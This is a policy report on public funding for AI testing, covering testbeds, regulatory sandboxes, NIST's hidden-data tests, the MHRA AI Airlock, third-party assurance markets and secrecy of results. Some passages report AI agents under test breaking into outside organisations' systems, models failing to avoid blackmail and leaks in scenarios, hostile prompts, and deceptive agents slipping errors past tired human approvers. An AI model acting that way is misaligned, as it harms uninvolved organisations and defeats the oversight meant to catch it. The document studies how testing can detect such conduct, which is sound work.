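Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can be competent at ordinary tasks without behaving well. Models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark and treat the results as exploratory. A capable system could pass every ordinary test and still be dangerous, but these results don't show how likely that is.

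Failing an ordinary test can still be informative about whether an agent is dangerous, even when passing is not. Suppose that 10% of agents are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous ones pass an ordinary test, as do 95% of the others. An agent that passes has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, barely below the original 10%, while one that fails has an 18% chance.

A government that already pays for customer-service tests of AI agents can learn more from them at little extra cost. The tester can leave a forbidden file where the agent can access it, have the simulated customer try to trick the agent, and check the agent's final report against the log of its actions. Testing whether an agent has weapons knowledge or conceals its abilities still requires specialists and separate tasks.

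## Testbeds and regulatory sandboxes

Different AI tests need different resources. A trial of a hospital tool needs patients' records and doctors with time to take part, while a test of a model's hacking ability needs a network it can attack without hurting anyone. Governments pay for several kinds of test site, but people use the same few words for all of them. "Sandbox" can mean a regulator's scheme for new products or a locked-down computer, and "testbed" can mean a field where a robot is tested or a set of images on a government server.

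### Three kinds of test environment

A technical testbed supplies the equipment, data and scoring for a trial. For instance, the maker of a weeding robot might take it to a test farm, where engineers measure how many weeds it removes and how many crops it damages. The maker then gets the results and advice on what to fix.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product. The regulator advises the firm on the law and sometimes relaxes a rule during the trial, but the firm often does the testing itself. Sometimes the main uncertainty is legal, such as whether a weight-loss chatbot counts as a medical device. The regulator also learns where its guidance needs improvement.

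An isolated computing environment, which software engineers also call a sandbox, stops a model under test from affecting anything outside it. Testers control what the model can connect to, watch what it does and can shut it down. AISI's simulated company networks need this kind of protection.

| Environment | What enters | What testers measure | What comes out | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
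| Technical testbed | Products near market, or models | Performance on set tasks | Scores and technical advice | Sometimes the test data |
| Regulatory sandbox | Products with an unsettled legal question | Safety and performance in use, and how the rules apply | Advice to the firm, lessons for guidance | Patients or customers |
| Isolated environment | Models that could do harm during the test | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Reports to developers or officials | Everyone outside |

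The shared vocabulary can mislead because "isolated" can mean different things. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the July 2026 programme that scores models on unseen data, as an "isolated testbed environment" for analysing model safety. AITE is isolated to keep the test data away from developers, which is a different engineering problem from containing an agent that tries to attack other computers.

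### The EU's sectoral facilities

In June 2023 the European Commission, EU member states and 128 partners launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023). They cover healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities, and each has a budget of €40m to €60m. The EU is contributing €110m over five years, and national governments, regional funds and the partners supply much of the rest. The €220m total comes to about €44m a year, somewhat less than AISI's original £60m. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)* lists sites in 16 member states.

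Any technology provider in Europe can use the facilities if its product is at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, the entry range set in the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. On this nine-point scale, level 6 is a prototype that works in a realistic setting and level 8 is a complete system that has passed its tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026), the cities facility offers traffic management platforms and digital twins (computer models of real places). The farming facility lists more than 200 services.

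Some of these services review paperwork. Median Technologies, a French company with about 250 employees, asked the health facility to check how it develops and evaluates its AI software, which helps doctors diagnose cancer from medical images. LNE, a French testing laboratory, reviewed the company's risk analysis and evaluation plan and identified missing information. The review helped the company towards certification but did not give hospitals a score for the software.

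By late 2025 the four facilities had supported more than 311 users, but nobody had systematic data on what those users gained. Dividing the total budget by 311 gives about €700,000 per user. That overstates the cost because the equipment will serve later users too, but it still suggests that a government should record users and results from the start.

Frontier assessors, who test the newest and most capable models for severe hazards, have little use for a test farm. But the overlap between their work and that of the test facilities may grow. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the EU's work programme for 2025 to 2027 funds bringing generative AI into the facilities, and many generative AI products run on the same general-purpose models that frontier assessors examine.

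### NIST's tests on unseen data

AITE has two kinds of voluntary participant. A data provider supplies a dataset that outsiders cannot get, along with a task, and learns how leading models perform on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name and scores on a leaderboard, with a measure of uncertainty.

The programme is still small. NIST (2026) launched it with three tests and results from a single model. The road map has four phases and aims for hundreds of tasks, but the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size of the first tests:

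- 641 trials in which a model reads images from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons;
- 10,000 trials in which it reads images of genetic data to help identify variants;
- 3,000 trials in which it looks for public emergencies in images.

The emergency test uses a detection cost function, which gives different weights to missed events and false alarms. In its usual form, the cost is

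*C* = *c*<sub>miss</sub> × *P*<sub>miss</sub> × *P*<sub>event</sub> + *c*<sub>false</sub> × *P*<sub>false</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>event</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>event</sub> is the share of images that show an emergency, *P*<sub>miss</sub> and *P*<sub>false</sub> are the two error rates, and the *c* terms measure how bad each error is. Suppose 1% of images show an emergency. One system misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2% of other images, while a second misses 2% and raises false alarms on 8%. The first system is better if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (0.070 against 0.089), but the second is better if a miss is 100 times as bad (0.099 against 0.120).

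A monitor that looks for requests about biological weapons makes the same two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, though a miss could do far more harm. A fire service and a biosecurity official could therefore use the same scoring code and choose how much weight to give each error, as long as the tester publishes both error rates.

Hidden data is useful for testing both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk, but NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting a model's results on these tasks to carry over to new ones. The agency protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret, so a test built on classified knowledge of weapons would have to run elsewhere.

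### Sandboxes run by regulators

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act during the trial, though it remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, the firm receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, moved the deadline for these sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament says duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, begin on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms will have four months before those duties apply, which may be too short for a proper trial.

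*What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the app developers' trade association ACT, says that the new law allows more real-world testing outside sandboxes and provides for an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies. Testing outside sandboxes is convenient for firms, but regulators may learn less from it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, opened its sandbox in 2016 so that firms could try new products on real customers under supervision. It added two AI schemes in 2025. The "Supercharged Sandbox" gives firms computing power and data for experiments, so it is mostly a technical testbed despite its name. AI Live Testing is closer to a regulatory sandbox, because it is for firms that are ready to use a system with customers and want the regulator's help.

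Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found that they had to design tests for each use and that suitable test data seldom existed. A permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed. It mainly matches organisations that use AI with testers, so it helps build a testing industry as well as check individual products.

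### Findings from the AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in April 2024 for AI products that count, or might count, as medical devices. The pilot took four of 36 applicants and the second phase took seven of 51, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The third phase has £3.6m over three years, or £1.2m a year, about 2% of AISI's original yearly budget.

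The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Companies tested three of the seven products in more than one environment. For the other four, experts only worked through scenarios in workshops. The regulator helped plan the tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The findings are therefore weaker evidence than a third-party evaluator's would be.

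The most detailed results concern TORTUS, a product that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its maker tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run, in which the software processes real cases alongside normal work. One safeguard removes invented content and worked well in both settings. The other blocks hostile prompts meant to manipulate the model. It sharply reduced output beyond the product's intended purpose in the virtual tests, but had no significant effect in the shadow run because the doctors were not trying to manipulate the model.

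The MHRA also reports that about 39% of real notes went beyond the intended purpose with guardrails off, and 20% with them on. This is hard to reconcile with the first finding unless some other control caused the drop, so the drop should not be attributed to the safeguard against hostile prompts.

TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use. If that means 11 in every 1,000 statements were wrong, a doctor who catches 90% of errors leaves about one in the notes. Workshop participants expected people to check less carefully as they came to trust a product. If the same doctor later catches only half the errors, five or six remain, even though the software has not changed. The MHRA suggests monitoring for this by tracking how long people spend on each review and how much they edit.

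Another product, from the weight-loss company Numan, had features that each seemed low-risk, including a long-term memory and advice tailored to a patient's condition. Together, these features led workshop participants to see a wellness product as a medical device. Companies that build products on another firm's model also found it hard to link changes in behaviour to any particular update.

### What workplace trials can tell a frontier assessor

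The finding about tired or trusting reviewers also applies to plans for controlling powerful agents that depend on a person approving what the agent does. A laboratory test with fresh, attentive reviewers will exaggerate how well that approval works. A bank or hospital can follow the same staff for months and measure how quickly they stop reading closely. This decline would probably do more damage with a deceptive agent, which could make its errors harder to see than the honest mistakes a doctor looks for when checking notes.

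Testing in workplaces also exposes faults that appear only when an agent uses several systems together. A factory agent may work well with the stock database and the ordering system separately, then order the same part twice because their records don't match. Like the Numan case, this is a reason to test a dangerous capability with all the tools an agent will have, rather than one at a time.

Ordinary trials provide much less evidence about deliberate misuse. If one user in 10,000 wants to do harm, a trial with 200 users has only a 2% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.9999^200), and that person would have good reason not to attack while a regulator was watching. Someone could easily draw the wrong lesson from the TORTUS result, because a safeguard against hostile prompts that makes no difference among cooperative doctors may still be essential against an attacker.

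These tests also come too late to provide much information about new models. The EU facilities are meant for products that nearly work, and a medical product may be built on a model that has been on sale for a year or more. Frontier assessors need to test a model before its release, sometimes with its safeguards off, and no hospital could responsibly run such a test on patients.

Sandboxes are also selective. The Airlock turned away most of its applicants, and the firms that apply are presumably more comfortable with scrutiny than those that don't. Failure rates among sandbox firms are therefore a poor guide to the whole market, though a problem that appears even among these firms is worth looking for elsewhere.

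### Agents that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that agents under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and it later paused external cyber evaluations.

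These incidents strengthen the case for public spending on secure environments. The victims had no part in the tests, so a tester that considers only its own losses will spend too little on containment. When containment fails, testing may also stop, which leaves both the developer and the government without results they need.

It is more doubtful that the money should go to the large developers, since they can afford their own security and could be made to pay for the harm they cause. The case is stronger for universities and small third-party evaluators, which need the same protection for far fewer tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), says that ways to build secure evaluation infrastructure are known but that practice lags behind what is possible. Much of the remaining work is engineering, along with deciding how much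 access each kind of test requires.

Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs. AITE provides part of this by hiding the data from developers. A facility that kept both the parameters and the tests secret could make developers more willing to allow deep testing. It would also suit a hospital that wants to test a commercial model on confidential records.

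Sharing a facility also concentrates the risk. If ten evaluators each run their own environment with an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18%. A shared facility with better staff might have only a 1% chance, but a breach there could expose the models and test tasks of all ten. Giving each evaluator separate machines and promptly deleting whatever a test no longer needs would limit the damage. A shared facility would not protect tests that developers continue to run on their own computers, including the many they run while a model is still in training.

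### Which parts the two purposes could share

Testers of everyday reliability and of catastrophic risk can most easily share scoring software, logs, procedures for hidden data and the legal agreements that let them use a model. Both can also use expertise in containment. A company that wants an agent to manage its customer database should first try it on an isolated copy, where a mistaken deletion harms nobody. Engineers who build isolated environments for hacking tests know how to set one up.

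Reliability trials and hazard tests mostly need separate sites. A hospital trial has to keep the model's safeguards on and involve ordinary staff, while a hazard test may require turning them off and using staff with security clearance. Sharing a network would put patients' records within reach of a model that testers had encouraged to hack into systems. The EU built four facilities even for ordinary products, because a hospital ward and a factory floor share little equipment.

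Hospital test facilities and frontier assessors could share some of their work. A hospital facility might build a realistic copy of a records system, with invented patients, to check an agent before a live trial. A frontier assessor could install the same copy in an isolated environment, add a hostile user and run a model that no hospital has yet bought. The assessor would save the cost of designing a realistic workplace, and the hospital would learn which weaknesses to fix before the next model arrives.

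## Public money for a market in third-party evaluation

Companies in the AI Airlock ran their own tests, and government testers could not supply all the outside testing that buyers need. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first company to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported Scale's view that governments would struggle to meet growing demand even if they built their own facilities. Scale had a commercial interest in this view, but the British and American institutes concentrate on the most capable models and leave most hospital and recruitment software to others.

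Private evaluators could do much of the remaining work for a fee. The field calls this work assurance, which means measuring how trustworthy a system is and telling the people who rely on it. Governments can support the market by giving grants, setting professional standards, accrediting firms, certifying methods, buying assurance themselves, creating a common pool for fees, or requiring audits by law.

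### Why the market may fail without help

Buyers often cannot tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one. Suppose a careful evaluation costs the evaluator £40,000 and is worth £60,000 to a hospital, while a superficial one costs £10,000 and is worth £15,000 (these figures are invented). If half the evaluators are careful and the hospital can't tell which, an evaluation is worth £37,500 to it on average. The hospital won't pay the £40,000 a careful evaluator needs, so careful evaluators leave the market. Only superficial evaluations remain, even though the hospital would pay for a careful one if it could identify it.

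A second problem is that the company under test usually chooses and pays the tester, and it may not want a careful test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, warned that AI companies may avoid rigorous auditors. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes the warning in *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an employee of one agency objected to a top rating, the bank could go to another.

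A company can get a faulty product passed by shopping around, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing the product by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a company that hires five has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5), and it can publish only that result.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models and documents, which gives developers another way to put pressure on them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the relationship as lopsided. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their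 account. Whoever is right, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

Finally, there may be too few customers. Fathom, an American nonprofit, campaigns for a system of licensed private evaluators. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that speakers at a Fathom event thought industry demand was still too weak, mainly because few companies knew about the services. They also said that venture capital firms were reluctant to invest in an unproven market. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British trade association techUK, is more optimistic. techUK sees growing demand from investors, insurers and corporate buyers, though its members include companies that sell assurance.

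The two accounts may describe different customers. Demand for tests of the most advanced models rose suddenly in autumn 2026, after AI agents attacked outside computer systems and the largest American developers promised to work with external auditors. There now seem to be too few evaluators for those models.

### What the British figures count

According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies worked in British AI assurance in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and produced £1.01bn of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). On average, each company employed about 24 people and produced £1.9m of gross value added.

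These figures cover much more than independent testing. The government counts work that developers and users do on their own systems as assurance, and it describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. It also reports 161 assurance firms based in the UK but doesn't explain how that figure relates to the 524. The market for independent tests is therefore smaller than £1.01bn, possibly much smaller.

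The government thinks the whole market could reach £18.8bn by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years to reach that size. The figure is a weak basis for deciding how much to spend because it reflects what the government hopes for more than what is likely to happen.

Evidence on the quality of the work is also thin. UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not approved any of the organisations that issue training certificates for assurance staff. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

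### Why the UK started with professional standards

To raise quality, the government considered certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms, and it chose to start with the people.

UKAS accredits a firm after checking that it can carry out a particular kind of test competently and impartially. This requires an agreed description of the test, and AI assurance firms offer such varied services that one description covering them all would be hard to write. UKAS was piloting a narrower scheme for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not how its AI behaves.

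Certifying methods would give customers a clearer idea of what they were buying. For example, an auditor could earn a quality mark for the way it measures bias. The government worried that a mark might lead customers to think experts agreed on a method when they did not, and might discourage firms from improving it. It also pointed to the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure computer products, where the cost put many firms off and approval took six months to a year on average. That is slow for AI, where new models appear every few months.

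Professional standards can develop before anyone has settled on the best test, because people can learn to record evidence properly and declare conflicts of interest while methods change. The government cites the UK Cyber Security Council, which defines the skills that security specialists need, as an example. But the government considered it too early to make AI auditing a fully regulated profession, because nobody had yet worked out what training auditors should have. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied the question with the government, found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

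In June 2026 the government and its partners launched the consortium meant to fill this gap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and techUK leads its industry group. In its first year the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs require and list the information that evaluators need from clients. Certification of individuals may follow, probably starting with auditors.

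This is a sensible order for a young field, but it doesn't address who pays. A well-trained auditor who fails a client's product can still lose the client. Accountancy was a long-established profession when Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, an American energy company that was also paying Andersen millions in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to argue that AI evaluators need a different source of income.

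### Grants and a measurement centre

The roadmap also created an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable systems. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund can support work such as research, pilot projects and prototypes in eight industries the government has made a priority.

In January 2026 the government announced £10.5m for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's physical measurement standards. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11m, only £0.5m remains for everyone else. The programme would then mainly fund a public laboratory and give little direct support to private evaluators.

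A public laboratory may still be the better use of the money, since firms have little reason to pay for methods that their competitors can copy. The laboratory also doesn't depend on AI developers for its income. But new methods help careful evaluators only if customers learn to ask for them.

Grants can also steer evaluators towards one purpose. In 2024 the government's Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The new fund is more than 20 times as large and targets the risks of highly capable AI. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues see grants as a way to encourage experiments and let several groups repeat each other's work, but with weaker public control over quality. They also suggest that a government could temporarily take on some of the evaluators'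 legal liability, since a small firm might otherwise have to accept a developer's terms.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. This system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors, checked their qualifications every two years, and could decertify them for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

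The safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The researchers took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

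- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

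Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system reduced such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives improved the reporting, and that the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

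Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops at the dirtiest plants. The plants had reason to take an accurate report seriously, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of those that submitted audits.

The new fee was 21,000 rupees (about $420 at the study's exchange rate) higher than the average price under the old system, and the repeat visits cost extra. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four parts. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from being known as lenient, and without the repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

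### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat's old system, which had certification, rotation and a legal duty to hire an auditor, is a warning against relying on those measures. The new system's results are harder to apply to AI, and the researchers urge caution in applying them to other industries.

Repeat checks would be easiest for automated tests. A second evaluator could run a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model and compare the scores, if the developer kept that version available. Checks on expert judgements would be harder to interpret. Two honest specialists may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are strong enough, so a difference between their reports would not show that either had cheated.

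The size of the market also matters. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that does three large audits a year has only a 49% chance, so a market with few audits would need to repeat most of them.

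Random assignment is also less useful with so few evaluators. CNBC names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as examples of the small groups that test the most advanced models, and most of these groups are nonprofits. If only three groups can do a particular test and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain to choose between at random.

### Separating the payer from the choice of evaluator

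Several proposals would apply parts of the Gujarat design to AI. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for a body that would accredit evaluators, provide funding and assign evaluators to audits neutrally. Developers would have no reason to look for a lenient evaluator because they could not choose one. The clearinghouse itself would need protection from developers' influence, since a developer that can influence who runs it may not need to influence the auditors.

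Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10m to $50m per company, which they say is close to the average audit fee at large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

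The money would grow with the industry, an advantage over a fixed government grant. But under a voluntary scheme, a company could leave if it disliked the results, and each company could benefit from public trust in the others' payments without paying itself. A compulsory levy would solve both problems. Koivula and Tlaie also propose less checking than there was in Gujarat, with no unannounced repeat tests.

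At least one developer supports the general idea. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's 2026 policy framework includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for evaluators. A large developer can afford fees more easily than a small competitor, so lawmakers should probably link each developer's contribution to its spending, as the pooled fund would.

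Another option is to keep the most sensitive work out of the market. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to use federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute, to check models against secret government thresholds for cyber capabilities. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The estimated cost is $30m to $75m in the first year and $20m to $50m a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That implies a running cost of roughly $0.7m to $3.3m per evaluation.

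At that price, a government would want to reserve these centres for models that might do severe harm. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour. Public institutes would develop tests that need classified information about biological weapons, while outside groups would receive grants to study how much AI helps novices with information that isn't secret.

### Public buyers and legal demand

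Governments can also create customers for evaluators. A health service could require an independent evaluation before buying an AI tool, choose the evaluator itself and pay the fee from its own budget. This avoids much of the conflict of interest, because the buyer wants to know about faults. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, recommends that governments review their procurement rules with the assurance market in mind. The UK could use the Treasury's £60m procurement scheme for this.

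Procurement is less effective for catastrophic risk. A hospital can insist on a test of the transcription tool it is buying, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

Laws can impose requirements on developers directly. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI evaluators. SB 813 provides for standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Both deal mainly with who supplies audits. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to take evaluators into their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*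 (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is also intended to create demand for audits.

About three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify who would pay the evaluators or how much access they would get.

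A legal requirement can increase the number of audits faster than the number of competent auditors. If a law requires 1,000 audits a year and careful evaluators can do only 200, less careful ones will do the rest. A narrow law reduces this risk because it can specify the method. New York City requires independent audits for racial and gender bias in hiring software, and Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) noted that the city had specified how to do them. Nobody has an equally settled method for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe.

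Rewarding companies for a certificate raises the stakes further. Under Fathom's plan, developers could volunteer for certification by a licensed evaluator in return for partial protection from lawsuits. An evaluator that failed to meet the government's safety standards could lose its licence. Scholl doubts this threat would work, because the rating agencies earned fees for years before their mistakes came to light. The same delay is likely with rare disasters. An evaluator that wrongly approves a dangerous model might collect fees for a decade without anything going wrong, while one that approves a faulty billing tool should hear from customers within weeks.

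### Does one market serve both purposes?

The British market mostly serves everyday purposes. The standards and services the UK government describes include performance tests, bias audits, risk assessments and reviews of how a company manages AI. These can help a bank or hospital, but few of the firms that sell them could test whether a frontier model would help someone make a virus.

Some skills should still transfer. A technical tester who checks a bank's AI agent learns to set up an agent, read its logs and look for mistakes that don't show in the final answer, and a hazard tester needs all of these skills. Firms that run clinical trials could probably run a trial of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, because they know how to recruit volunteers and compare groups fairly. If one in 50 of the 12,500 people in British assurance could move into hazard testing, that small field would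 gain 250 people, a large number for its size.

Auditors who review documents and policies would find it harder to move into catastrophic-risk testing. The Turing Institute's research found that their roles depend more on leadership and strategy, while technical roles require a detailed understanding of complex AI systems. Public money for training would therefore help catastrophic-risk testing more if it went to technical assessment, although ordinary customers may have more use for general auditors.

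The main danger is that public support will produce certificates based on weak tests. Suppose that 20% of AI products for hospitals have a serious fault, and that no test rejects a sound product. If a hospital runs its own test and catches 60% of faulty products, 9% of those it accepts will be faulty (0.08/0.88). If it drops its own test and relies on a certifier that catches 90% of faulty products, the figure falls to 2%. But if the certifier catches only 30%, the figure rises to 15%, and the hospital would have been safer keeping its own test.

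An accurate certificate can also mislead. A developer might truthfully advertise that an accredited firm has certified its management of AI, and a minister might take this as evidence that the developer's newest model is safe to release. Governments that subsidise or require certificates could reduce this risk by making each one list the system version tested, the tests the evaluator ran and the dangers the evaluator did not examine.

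## Secret and published test results

A certificate can list the tests behind it only if the evaluator is free to describe them. There is rarely a strong reason to keep tests of everyday reliability secret. Hospitals need scores to compare products, and scientists need to see the methods to find mistakes in them. There is more reason to keep hazard tests secret, because a question about growing a virus, published with its correct answer, could help someone grow one.

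Published tasks can leak into training data, which distorts both reliability and hazard tests. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions on a subject and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A hazard test can also understate what a model can do. If a developer trains a model to refuse the published questions, the model will look safe but may still answer the same questions when they are reworded.

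### What a tester can withhold

A tester can keep any of five things secret, and the costs and benefits differ for each.

| What the tester withholds | Who most needs it | What publication could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Scientists checking the test | Instructions for an attack, or answers for training data |
| Methods and error rates | Anyone deciding how far to trust a score | Prompts and tools that draw dangerous help from a model |
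| Scores | Buyers, and firms planning their defences | Which model would be most useful to an attacker |
| The fact that a test took place | Buyers and the public | A developer's release plans |
| The decision that followed | Developers and their customers | Roughly where the threshold lies |

The case for secrecy is strongest for tasks, and it applies to ordinary tests too. NIST hides its data on quantum dots and public emergencies. Scale AI held back the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, its policy chief Max Fenkell told FedScoop. But hidden tasks are harder to correct. Researchers could remove the faulty tasks from the τ-bench customer-service benchmark because they could read its answer key.

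Hiding scores probably protects less. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that generally more capable models also tended to score higher on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons. If that still holds, an attacker can use any public ranking of general capability to guess which models would be most useful.

A government that publishes both test scores and its decisions about which models to restrict reveals roughly where its threshold is. If it restricts a model that scores 70 but not one that scores 55, the threshold is somewhere between those scores. A developer could then try to keep its next model's score just below that range.

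Secrecy about whether a test took place makes a developer's silence hard to interpret. If buyers knew that every leading model had gone through a review, they could treat silence about the result as a bad sign. When testing is optional and confidential, silence may mean only that nobody tested the model.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

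Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

The testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, not biology or chemistry. They allow officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and they don't require NIST's testing centre to stop publishing.

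On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had separately told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre would continue testing and share its findings inside government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. The White House replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but did not address the claim.

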